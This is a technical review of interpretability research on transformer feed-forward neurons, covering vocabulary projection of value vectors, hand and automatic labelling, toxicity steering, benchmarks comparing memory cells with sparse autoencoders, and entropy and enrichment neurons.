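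Labels written from a neuron's top-activating text may not explain its weaker activations well. Avrahamy and colleagues tested such descriptions for 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B against descriptions that their own method built from directions in the weights. A language model judged which description better explained why a neuron was active on a given input. On inputs ranked 100th to 500th by activation, the weight-based descriptions won 63% to 69% of comparisons with the strongest activation-based ones, a larger margin than on the top 100. Even the 500th-ranked input is extreme in a dataset of millions of tokens, so labels written from the top examples may start to fail at activations still well above ordinary levels.

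Another weakness is that only one student labelled each key, so we can't measure agreement between annotators. In the BERT study, one annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 sets of sentences and another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets. The average of 3.6 patterns per key could therefore have been quite different with other students. The finding that most top prefixes share something is probably more reliable, since many of the patterns are as obvious as a repeated last word.

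Bolukbasi and colleagues also used the same data in a better way, sorting sentences into five bands from weakest to strongest activation and counting how often each word occurred in each band. Within a single dataset, the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of the neuron-word pairs. It did so in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs. This is much more than chance would give, so some directions have a consistent meaning, but they are far rarer than the top sentences suggest.

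### Whether a value vector predicts what comes next

To test the other half of the conjecture, Geva and colleagues projected every value vector onto the vocabulary and took its top token. They then found the prefix that most strongly activated the matching key and looked up the next word in the training text. The agreement rate, which is the share of cells where the two match, is close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and then rises to 3.5%. A uniform random guess from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would be right 0.0004% of the time.

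The 3.5% rate is thousands of times higher than chance but still low, at about 143 cells in a layer of 4,096. Even if all six upper layers reached that rate, only about 860 cells would pass, or 1.3% of the model's cells.

The test is too strict in one respect. A value vector that promotes drinks in general fails if it ranks "coffee" first and the text continues with "tea". Geva and colleagues found that the actual next word tends to rank higher in the upper layers, so some vectors that fail the test still rank that word near the top.

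But the chance level is too low, because it treats all tokens as equally likely. Roughly one word in twenty in English text is "the". If every value vector in a layer had "the" at the top, the agreement rate would be around 5% even if the keys and value vectors were unrelated. A better control would shuffle the value vectors among the keys of the same layer and measure how much agreement remains.

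The strongest cases are more convincing. Geva and colleagues picked the 100 value vectors that gave the highest probability to their top token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16, and compared each with its key's top 50 prefixes. For 46 of the vectors, at least one prefix continued with the predicted token. One match in 50 is a weak requirement, and the vector that predicts "jail" matched only two prefixes. Others matched most of theirs, such as the vectors that predict "part" (92%, including "owing in large") and "line" (84%, including "one ship of the"). These cells look like memories of set phrases. The agreement test doesn't show whether any cell stores a fact, such as which city a building is in.

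The rate may be near zero in layers 1 to 10 because the value vectors there don't represent next tokens, or because they represent them in a form that the output embedding can't decode. Geva and colleagues say that their projection assumes "(naïvely)" that all layers use the same embedding space, and they suggest that the lower layers may not. So the result doesn't test the conjecture in the lower layers, and supports it for a small minority of cells in the upper ones.

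The sublayer's top token usually differs from every individual cell's top token, so single cells don't usually determine what the sublayer predicts. When at least one cell matched, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of" in 60% of cases, and the prefix was shorter than five tokens in 43%. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual cells may hold very common patterns, while other predictions require many cells together.

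### From next tokens to concepts

In 2022, Geva and colleagues asked the looser question of whether a value vector's top tokens share a theme. They used the same 16-layer model, now called WikiLM, and the 12-layer version of GPT-2. They sampled ten value vectors per layer, 160 from WikiLM and 120 from GPT-2, and graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of each vector's top 30 tokens. The students also labelled ten random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, and a sample of whole sublayer outputs.

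| Vectors projected | Top tokens that fit a concept, WikiLM | Top tokens that fit a concept, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | 55.1% | 37% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole sublayer outputs | 39.4% | 46% |
| Whole sublayer outputs, not counting concepts made up of stop words or punctuation | 19.7% | 11.8% |

Random vectors score well above zero because people find patterns in almost any list of 30 words. A reader who sees a theme in a single word list can't tell whether it is one of these chance patterns. But the totals understate the difference between real and random vectors. WikiLM's vocabulary contains many names, and all the patterns in its random vectors were groups of names. In GPT-2, the students assigned 24.9% of the value vectors' top tokens to semantic concepts, compared with 4% for random vectors. With only ten random vectors per model, the exact figures are uncertain,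 but the students' imagination alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap, which is good evidence that training has given value vectors some thematic structure.

It is weaker evidence that any given list describes its vector well. Even among real value vectors, 45% of the top tokens in WikiLM and 63% in GPT-2 fit no concept. Geva and colleagues argue that the labelling underestimates how common concepts are, because the students saw words without context, some words were fragments or had several meanings, and some themes, such as "villages in Europe near rivers", required specialist knowledge. The students spent an average of 8.5 minutes labelling each vector.

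Their one fully labelled example supports this, but it also shows an error in the other direction. The student assigned 24 of the vector's 30 tokens to positions and directions, among them "front", "rear" and "aft". "Hind" got no label, probably because the dictionary note beside it described a spotted fish. But the student also recorded a second concept, naming, from only three tokens ("Name", "name" and "surname"), although the instructions required four. Looser themes and more background knowledge would help people find real concepts they now miss, but would also make it easier to find themes in random vectors. The reply therefore doesn't justify raising the figure for value vectors without also raising the baseline.

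The whole outputs are harder to reconcile with the memory view. In both models, they are less readable than random vectors when stop words and punctuation are excluded. Geva and colleagues take this as a reason to study value vectors separately. But the sublayer adds their sum to the residual stream, and if that sum reads mostly as stop words and punctuation, the themes of individual cells may largely cancel or have little effect on the prediction.

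The labelling also changed the memory view. In both models the students found concepts in every layer, including those where the top tokens had almost never matched the next word. Geva and colleagues concluded that value vectors represent general concepts rather than specific tokens. This fits the data better than the original conjecture, but the claim that a vector represents a concept is harder to refute than the claim that it predicts a particular word, because many different continuations fit the same concept.

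Geva and colleagues projected the value vectors without GPT-2's normalisation. When they repeated the projection with normalisation, the two lists of top 30 tokens overlapped by 64.5% on average, compared with almost no overlap for random vectors. They regard this as agreement, and it is probably enough to support a claim about a vector's broad theme. But a list that changes this much is weaker evidence for a claim about one particular word.

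### Promotion or veto

The two papers also disagree about how the sublayers change a prediction. In 2020, Geva and colleagues compared the top token before and after each feed-forward sublayer. It usually stayed the same, even though the sublayer's own output had a different top token. When it did change, the new top token was rarely the sublayer's and more often a third token. Geva and colleagues conjectured that the sublayer acts as a "veto", lowering the top token's score so that another token can overtake it.

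Geva and colleagues tested this in their 2022 paper. In each sublayer, they took the ten cells with the largest contributions, measured by the size of the coefficient times the length of the value vector, and recorded the scores these cells gave to particular tokens. In the 24-layer GPT-2, a token that rose to first place and stayed there received an average score of 1.3, with a high of 8.5 and a low of −4.9. A token that lost first place received an average of 0.1, with a high of 4.0 and a low of −3.6. If the cells had pushed it down, its average should have been clearly negative. Geva and colleagues conclude that tokens mostly lose first place because the sublayer promotes others past them.

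This evidence is stronger than what supported the conjecture, but it is incomplete. By the same measure of size, the ten largest cells typically supply only about 5% of the total contribution, and more than 10% in some layers. Thousands of smaller contributions make up the rest, and if many of these were slightly negative for the leading token, their sum could amount to a veto. The last few layers are an exception, because some of their largest cells strongly lower the leading token's score. Geva and colleagues trace the extreme scores to small groups of value vectors, 1.7% of those in GPT-2, which promote either very rare or very common tokens. The largest cells are therefore better described as promoting tokens in most layers, though the veto description may still be right for the last few.

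### Turning up ten vectors

Labelling can show that a list has a theme, but not that the theme affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) therefore classes vocabulary projection as correlative, and uses "causal" only for methods that test which tokens become more likely when a feature is amplified. The toxicity experiment by Geva and colleagues is causal in this sense.

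Researchers searched the word lists of the 24-layer GPT-2 for terms such as "safe" and "peace", and in under five minutes picked ten value vectors with coherent, harmless themes. One list begins with "transparency" and "disclosure", and another consists mostly of forms of "thanks". They then fixed these vectors' coefficients at 3, a high value, while the model continued 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations, as rated by the Perspective API, an automated scorer, fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 21.7 to 25.3, so the model lost some fluency.

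As a control, Geva and colleagues drew a second set of ten vectors at random from those whose word lists the API had rated as non-toxic. Turning these up reduced the toxic share only to 52.7%. The size of the reduction therefore depended on what the lists contained, which supports reading them. The comparison is slightly imperfect, because the hand-picked vectors all come from layers 14 to 23, close to the output, whereas a random draw would normally include earlier layers.

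The experiment shows what these vectors can do when someone forces them on at every position, but not what they contribute when the model sets their coefficients itself. It also used vectors chosen for their unusually clear lists, so it gives no estimate of how often a typical list would predict an effect.

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a classifier to recognise toxic comments from the same model's hidden states, then searched for the value vectors closest to the classifier's direction. When projected, these vectors gave insults and swear words. This is a useful check on projection, since the search hadn't used word lists. Subtracting a layer 19 vector from the hidden state at the last layer lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305. But subtracting a vector there that reads as swear words lowers the logits of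 swear words almost by definition, so the result confirms the direct effect but is little evidence of what the vector does from its normal place in layer 19.

They then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected continuations. The model became less toxic, but the toxic vectors barely changed. They were less active, which suggested that the model had learned to bypass them. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) tested how much of the reduction this bypassing explains in several models. It counted a neuron as toxic if any of its value vector's top ten tokens was toxic, then set those neurons in the original model to their activations after training. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the reduction therefore came from elsewhere, even though the neurons found through word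 lists could produce toxic text.

### Later models

The hand labelling in 2020 and 2022 covered WikiLM and the small GPT-2, both tiny by current standards. Researchers have mostly checked newer models with other measures instead of human labels, such as the automatic benchmarks in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*.

Avrahamy and colleagues measured how strongly each value vector concentrates its effect on a few tokens. They used kurtosis, which is high when a few scores are extreme and the rest are close to average. In OLMo-2 7B, a model with published training checkpoints, typical kurtosis is near zero before training and rises sharply early in training, most in the middle and final layers. Other model families show a similar pattern across layers. This supports the 2022 finding that training creates the structure in word lists.

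Published examples also appear to be unrepresentative. Earlier researchers had identified "concept vectors" in Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. These are value vectors with a single clear theme, and removing one makes the model worse at writing about that theme. Avrahamy and colleagues compared the kurtosis of these vectors with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector was at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B. They regard most neurons as mixtures of several concepts.

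Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, examined every neuron in three training runs of a 405-million-parameter model. Only one neuron in twelve changed the next-token logits by more than a quarter of the gap between the two highest, and five in six of these were in the last quarter of the layers. The proportion depends on the threshold, but the concentration near the output resembles the 2020 result, where keys and value vectors agreed only from layer 11 up. About seven neurons in ten had little effect on the logits and added a vector that opposed the input direction that had activated them, which later layers then picked up. These neurons poorly fit the description of a memory that recognises a pattern and supplies the next word.

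## Automatic scoring against untrained models and learned features

Labelling value vectors by hand takes minutes each, and one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google released in 2024, has 9,216 of them, so researchers have a language model write the labels. It reads texts that strongly activate a neuron and writes a short description, such as "units of weight and length". Given only this description and some new texts, it then predicts which of the new texts activate the neuron. The share of correct predictions is called the auto-interpretation score. This test is stricter than the hand labelling because a label that fits only the texts it came from will predict badly on new ones.

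Most work of this kind scores the features of an added network instead of the model's own neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite one of the model's activation vectors as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. A transcoder predicts a feed-forward sublayer's output from its input, also using a few active features. In both networks, each feature has input weights that set its activation and an output vector that the activation multiplies. A memory cell has the same structure, so the same tests apply to memory cells and to both kinds of feature.

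### The tests

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, combined eight measures of a sparse autoencoder's quality, including auto-interpretation. Four of the others matter here:

- Sparse probing picks the few features whose activations differ most between texts with and without some property, such as positive sentiment, and trains a simple classifier on those features alone.
- Absorption measures how far one simple concept is scattered over several features. A feature for words beginning with S might stay inactive on some of them because more specific features have taken over. A low score is better.
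- Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, go together. It measures how much the classifier improves when one removes the features most related to the unwanted property.
- RAVEL edits a fact. It copies feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan (causality) and still gives French as the language spoken there (isolation).

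### Memory cells against learned features

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* ran these tests on the memory cells of five models, from Pythia-70M to Gemma-2-9B, and on published sparse autoencoders and transcoders for the same models where these existed. It also scored the cells of untrained models with random weights. The results below are for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

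| Test | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Memory cells | Ten most active cells only | Untrained model's cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Auto-interpretation | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
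| RAVEL isolation | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
| RAVEL causality | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |
| Share of the output's variance reproduced | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |

They conclude that memory cells and sparse autoencoders are about equally interpretable, partly because the gaps are small compared with the error bars. But the error bars are wide (about ±0.16 for sparse probing) largely because some datasets are harder than others, and every method faced the same datasets. A better yardstick comes from Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, who reran SAEBench on one fixed autoencoder with different random seeds. By this measure, two auto-interpretation scores have to differ by 0.016 to stand out from the noise. For sparse probing the threshold is 0.012 with five features and 0.035 with one. The autoencoder's lead of 0.019 in sparse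 probing could therefore be noise, depending on the number of features, but its lead of 0.072 in auto-interpretation is probably real. (Chanin's thresholds come from a different autoencoder and don't cover the choice of datasets.)

The difference between the trained cells and the autoencoder looks even larger when measured against the untrained model. In Gemma, the untrained model scores 0.679 on auto-interpretation, and the trained cells close only 30% of the gap between that score and the autoencoder's. In layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, where the untrained model scores 0.656, the cells 0.751 and the autoencoder 0.817, the cells close 59% of the gap. They do better on sparse probing, closing 60% of the gap in Gemma and 93% in Llama. So "nearly as interpretable" is a fair description of the probing results in Llama, but a generous one of the auto-interpretation results in Gemma.

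The auto-interpretation scores are informative only for comparing methods, since their absolute values mean very little. In this version of the test, the language model judges 14 texts, exactly two of which activate the feature. A judge that called every text inactive would be right about 12 of the 14 and score 0.857, higher than any score in the table.

The other rows do not clearly favour either side. Memory cells have almost perfect absorption scores, but the untrained model also beats the autoencoder on absorption, so a good score requires no training. The autoencoder scores four times as high as the cells on spurious correlation removal, but this test is unreliable. The researchers warn that its results depend heavily on the number of features removed. When Chanin tried it on artificial data with known true features, a perfect set of features scored below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders.

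RAVEL is the only test in the table that measures the model's own answers, and every method fails it, changing the intended attribute about 1% of the time at best. The high isolation scores mean little, because an edit that changes nothing also leaves the other attributes alone. One likely reason the edits fail is that they affect a single sublayer's output, while the residual stream already carries information about the city from earlier layers.

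Keeping only the ten most active cells at each position raises the auto-interpretation score to 0.772, almost level with the autoencoder. But these ten cells reproduce only 16% of the variance in the sublayer's output, whereas the autoencoder, with about 100 features active at a time, reproduces 70%. The cells that are easiest to describe therefore account for a small part of the output, which is a problem for anyone who explains a prediction by its top few cells. Part of the gain may also come from sparsity itself, because the untrained model in the comparison had all its cells active.

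### Why an untrained model scores so well

Random weights can score 0.798 in sparse probing because each token has its own vector even in an untrained model, and the random layers preserve much of the difference between tokens. Many of the properties that SAEBench probes for, such as the language of a text or the profession in a biography, can be identified from individual words. Out of thousands of neurons, a few will by chance respond more to French words than to English ones, and the probe selects those. The number of candidates therefore matters when comparing scores. Karvonen and colleagues used the coordinates of the hidden state as their baseline, which scored 0.65, and all their autoencoders beat it easily. But the autoencoders had up to 65,000 features to select from, while the hidden state of Gemma-2-2B has only 2,304 coordinates.

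Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found a similar effect in auto-interpretation. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights, a different baseline from scoring an untrained model's own neurons. In the larger models, the features scored about as well as those from the trained versions. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, and the scores fell to near chance. These results suggest that the readable structure comes from the tokens.

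Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens activate a feature. In the trained models this number rises in later layers, but in the random models most features respond to one or a few tokens in every layer. A feature that fires only on "Tuesday" is easy to describe and its activity is easy to predict, so it gets a high score without reflecting anything the model has learned. They recommend routinely testing against random models and measuring how abstract features are.

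A third baseline makes the autoencoder itself partly random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept each feature's output vector close to its random starting point and got an auto-interpretation score of 0.88, against 0.90 for normal training. However, the vectors could still turn by up to 37 degrees, and the weights that determine when a feature is active were free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues froze those weights instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Auto-interpretation therefore does detect learning if the baseline is strict enough, but high scores are still easy to get, so coming close to a sparse autoencoder's score is only weak evidence in favor of memory cells.

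### Readable and faithful

Memory cells are part of the model, whereas an autoencoder's features belong to a separate network and may not match anything the model computes. These scores don't capture that advantage, which makes the cells faithful as units but doesn't guarantee that a description of a cell is faithful. Auto-interpretation and sparse probing use only a cell's activations, so its scores on both would stay the same if its value vector were replaced with random numbers. The results are therefore no evidence about the word lists read from value vectors.

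The cells aren't very readable to people, either. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, one researcher looked at the top ten texts for each of 50 features per source, without knowing the source. The researcher found no clear pattern for 36 of the 50 memory cells, 35 of the 50 autoencoder features and 23 of the 50 transcoder features. The cells were about as interpretable as the autoencoder features, but about 70% of each were uninterpretable. The 2020 labelling, which found a pattern for every key, used a looser standard.

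The researchers also checked whether the transcoder's features matched the sublayer's. They paired each transcoder feature with the memory cell whose value vector pointed in the most similar direction, measured by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle). Only 3.2% of the 16,384 transcoder features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.9, while 66% had none above 0.3. Of the memory cells, 5.7% had a close counterpart among the transcoder features and 41% had none. In a sample of 50 matched features, 23 showed a clear pattern, compared with 9 of 50 unmatched cells.

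The transcoder may have split the cells' mixed contents into simpler parts, or it may have invented features that the sublayer doesn't have. The researchers say they can't tell from their analysis which explanation is right. Suppose a transcoder feature is an equal blend of 12 value vectors at right angles to one another. Its cosine similarity to each of them is $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$, so it counts as having no counterpart, even though it is made entirely of value vectors. Low similarity is therefore weak evidence that the transcoder invented a feature. But it does show that two quite different sets of features can get similar benchmark scores, so the scores don't show which set better describes how the model works.

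### What activates a neuron and what it promotes

A description based on activating texts describes a neuron's key, while a word list describes its value vector, so the two can differ and both be correct. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* describes a feature that is active on texts about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

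The study compares three ways of describing a feature. The usual one gives a language model the texts that activate the feature most. Another gives it the top and bottom 50 tokens of the feature's vocabulary projection. The last amplifies the feature while the model runs on 32 random prompts, and uses the tokens whose logits change most. Each description then faces two tests:

- In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the first five activate the feature more on average.
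- In the output test, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues prompts such as "I think", and do the same with two random features. A language model has to pick the texts that fit the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

Descriptions based on activating texts scored highest on the input test. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they passed 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for vocabulary projection. An irrelevant description should pass about half the time, so the word lists from vocabulary projection carry some information about what activates a neuron, though considerably less than the activating texts.

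The order reversed on the output test. For autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, projection passed 56.5% of the time, amplification 54.9% and activation-based descriptions 49.2%. Projection did as well as amplification even though it needs only one matrix multiplication. Projection did worse in early layers, as expected if many layers separate a feature from the output. Features in feed-forward layers were harder to describe. The best descriptions, which combined several methods, passed about 45% to 50% of the time, compared with about 66% for the residual stream.

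The output test is better evidence for word lists than any SAEBench score, because the amplified feature passes through all the later layers before the model produces its text. The test therefore measures the feature's total effect, whereas the list describes only its direct effect. But the test fixes the feature at a high value at every position, which may never happen in normal use, and a description only has to fit the resulting text better than it fits the text from two random features. Passing the test shows that a list is relevant to the output, but not which route the effect took or what the feature contributes at its usual strength.

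The researchers compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 autoencoder features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The descriptions were similar in 41% of cases, and in 23% the word list gave a more general version of the same concept. In another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, as in the war example, and in 13% they had no clear relation. Agreement is probably rarer among features in general, since this sample left out every feature with a failed description.

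### Picking features by their word lists

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features separately on input and output to find ones that are good for steering, which means amplifying a feature to push the model's text towards a topic. Both scores use the 20 tokens at the top of a feature's vocabulary projection. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score is roughly the probability the model gives to the highest-ranked token from the list when the feature is strongly amplified on the prompt "In my experience,".

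One study scored 100 autoencoder features from the residual stream at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Few features scored high on both matching the input and affecting the output. In the first half of the layers, the lists tended to match the input but have almost no effect on the output, and in the last third the reverse was true.

One feature in layer 8 has a word list consisting of forms of "primary", and it is active on that word. Amplifying it moderately did little, but amplifying it a lot made the model write "school" over and over. The later layers apparently used the feature as evidence that the previous word was "primary" and predicted what usually follows. The list was easy to read and correct about the input, but a researcher using it to predict the output would have expected the wrong word. A feature in layer 22 with a list of forms of "hair" produced sentences about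 hair, as its list suggested.

About 60% of the features had output scores below 0.01, meaning that even strong amplification hardly raised the probability of the words on their own lists. This may be the most direct measurement here of how often a word list fails to predict a feature's effect, although it comes from one prompt and from autoencoder features rather than memory cells.

Discarding features with low output scores made steering more successful, while discarding the same number at random did not. But Arad and colleagues measured success by counting words from the list in the generated text, which is close to what the output score measures. AxBench, a steering benchmark in which a language model rates the text, is a more independent test. Using features from the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, they found that keeping only those with output scores of at least 0.1 raised the average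 rating from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their results with AxBench's original, lower figures. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the improvement is 1.9-fold in layer 20 and 1.2-fold in layer 31. Asking for the topic in the prompt instead of steering scored about 1.07.

The filter works because it runs the model. A feature's word list is a guess about what the feature promotes, and the amplification experiment shows that the guess is right for a minority of features. Features in the middle layers tend to score low on both measures. Some may have little effect on the model, and others may have a large effect by changing what later layers compute, but comparing their word lists with the input and output doesn't distinguish the two groups.

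## What the weights reveal about neurons that word lists miss

Vocabulary projection uses only part of the information in a neuron's weights. The ranked list doesn't show how far apart the scores are, how long the value vector is, or how that vector relates to the neuron's own key. Researchers can calculate all of this for every neuron in a model, usually without running the model. They have found some neurons whose word lists are close to noise and others that mostly counteract their own input.

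### Neurons that change the model's confidence

A few neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 have unusually long value vectors that barely favour any token. This is odd because training penalises large weights, so a long vector that did nothing should have shrunk. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), explains what these neurons do. Researchers call them entropy neurons, after the standard measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over tokens, which is higher when the model is less confident.

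To find them, Stolfo and colleagues took the cosine similarity between a value vector $v$ and each token's column $u_y$ of the output embedding, and calculated its variance over the vocabulary:

$$\mathrm{LogitVar}(v)=\mathrm{Var}_y\left(\frac{v\cdot u_y}{\|v\|\,\|u_y\|}\right).$$

The variance of a neuron's effects across the logits is high for a neuron that promotes a few words and very low for an entropy neuron, which shifts all the logits by about the same amount and so leaves the probabilities almost unchanged.

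Such a long vector can have so little effect because the output embedding barely responds to some directions. A singular value decomposition of the output embedding divides GPT-2 Small's hidden state into 768 perpendicular directions and measures how strongly the output embedding responds to each. The response is close to zero for roughly the dozen weakest directions. These form a near-null space, and the value vectors of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely inside it.

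But entropy neurons still lengthen the hidden state, and the final normalisation divides by its size. Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and an entropy neuron then adds enough in the near-null space to double that size. The logits become 2, 1 and 0, which keeps their order but lowers the top token's probability from 87% to 67%.

Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by replacing a neuron's activation with its average and measuring how much the model's prediction error changed. They did this once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

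The size of the effect depends on the text. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small a sequence of 100 tokens twice in a row, so it could predict the second half confidently by copying. When they kept one entropy neuron from rising above its first-half average, entropy in the second half fell by up to 70%. On ordinary web text, the same neuron slightly increases prediction error when the model is right and prevents much larger errors when the model is confidently wrong. When Baroni and colleagues removed their three neurons from GPT-2 Medium, entropy fell by just over 3% and prediction error changed by 0.1%.

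An earlier study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), fixed an entropy neuron's activation at chosen values and found that this changed entropy more than doing the same to random neurons. It also found a neuron with the opposite effect. But it cautioned that fixed values don't show how a model normally uses a neuron, and that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes lowered entropy. The experiments by Stolfo and colleagues largely address the first concern, since they start from activations that occur on real text.

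These neurons may do more than rescale the logits. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied cases where the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training. Removing the entropy neurons was more likely than removing random sets of neurons to change whether the model relied on the prompt or its training. Rescaling doesn't reorder the logits, apart from the effect of any bias term, so the selected neurons probably have some other effect as well.

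Entropy neurons also don't account for every difference in confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after the additional training that turns them into assistants. It found mostly the same entropy neurons, with similar weights, and concluded that they can't explain why the two versions differ in confidence. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because a neuron can become more or less active while its weights stay the same, as the toxic vectors in GPT-2 did after DPO training.

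Sorting an entropy neuron's 50,257 almost equal scores still produces a top-30 word list, but the list doesn't show how small the differences between the scores are. Publishing the variance of the scores alongside the list would show this with almost no extra work.

The variance wouldn't help with another group that Stolfo and colleagues describe, token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One such neuron in Pythia-410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones, so its word list is probably a set of unrelated rare tokens. The neuron makes the model less confident and brings its predictions closer to the overall frequencies of words, because the model tends to predict common words even more often than they occur. A list of promoted tokens could describe this neuron's direct effect correctly without revealing its function.

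### Neurons that repeat their input

In the memory view, a key recognises a pattern and the value vector supplies something new, such as the next word. Gerstner and Schütze checked how different the two are in 12 gated models by measuring the cosine similarity between each neuron's input vector $k_i$ and output vector $v_i$. A high positive cosine indicates enrichment, at least when the neuron's gate is open. A strongly negative one indicates what they call depletion, in which the neuron removes some of the direction it detects. Flipping the signs of both vectors reverses a gated neuron's word list but leaves this cosine unchanged, so the cosine has a more definite meaning than the words at the top of the list.

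A cosine counts as high here if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. Two random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama-3.2-3B would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 or −0.02, so hardly any neuron would pass by chance. In that model, 25% of neurons write along a direction that they also read, through either the input vector or the gate vector. In layers 7 to 11, the share reaches 50%. More than 80% of these neurons perform conditional enrichment, meaning that their input and output vectors are similar, their gate vector points in a different direction, and the gate determines whether the neuron amplifies its input. In all 12 models, the typical cosine is positive in the early and middle layers and negative at the end.

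Gerstner and Schütze also examined six neurons near the end of OLMo-7B, one from each of their classes. They chose neurons with unusually clear word lists.

| Main word in the list | When the neuron is strongly active | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|
| review | The model already expects "review" | Promotes "review" further |
| well | The model already expects "well", as after "Oh," | Promotes "well" further |
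| again | Often on punctuation before words such as "meanwhile" or "instead" | Suppresses "again" |
| these | The model expects words such as "today" or "nowadays", but not "these" | Promotes "these", as in "these days" |
| when | The model expects a word about time, but not "when" | Promotes "when" through a negative coefficient |
| there | The model expects a word for a place, as after "here or" | Promotes "there" |

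The six neurons don't all work the same way, although their word lists alone would suggest that they are of one kind, each tied to a single word. The "these" neuron fits the memory view well, since it supplies a word that the model wasn't yet predicting. The "review" neuron amplifies a prediction that other parts of the model have already made, so the information that determines when to write "review" is mostly stored elsewhere. The "again" neuron is harder to classify because, when "again" is a plausible continuation, as after "once", its gate is slightly negative and it promotes the word it usually suppresses.

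Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that neurons chosen for their clarity may not be typical. Enrichment can also be more than repetition. A neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could have a high cosine because related concepts often have similar vectors, and it would be a good candidate for a memory. A high cosine therefore can't show whether a neuron only repeats its input or adds a closely related fact. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment neurons help with an early step in recalling facts, but they hadn't yet tested this by removing any.

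### When the gate is closed

A neuron with similar input and output vectors can also do the opposite of what its weights suggest. Swish, the function applied to the gate in SwiGLU, falls to −0.278 for moderately negative inputs. If a neuron's output vector equals its input vector $k_i$, and $x\cdot k_i$ is 2, a gate input of 3 gives a coefficient of about 5.7, and the neuron adds a lot more of that direction. But a gate input of −1.28 gives a coefficient of about −0.56, so the neuron subtracts some of it.

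Each subtraction is small, but *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) found that together they have a large effect. In the middle layers of ten gated models, 53% to 91% of neurons have input and output vectors that point at least slightly the same way. On a typical token, 62% to 83% of gates are closed. The feed-forward sublayer as a whole therefore shrinks most of what it receives, by an average of 15% to 46% depending on the model.

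This affects how well a word list from an earlier layer predicts a vector's total effect. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that the next sublayer amplifies between a fifth and a third of directions and shrinks the others. This uneven scaling can change the order of the words in the list.

They also tested an earlier interpretation, that each layer adds candidate features and the next selectively removes the inappropriate ones. If so, the next sublayer should shrink what the previous layer just wrote at that position more than it shrinks other directions. But it shrank the previous layer's output at a different token at least as much, and a random direction nearly as much. Subtraction by the next layer is therefore poor evidence that the model is selectively removing a particular word or concept.

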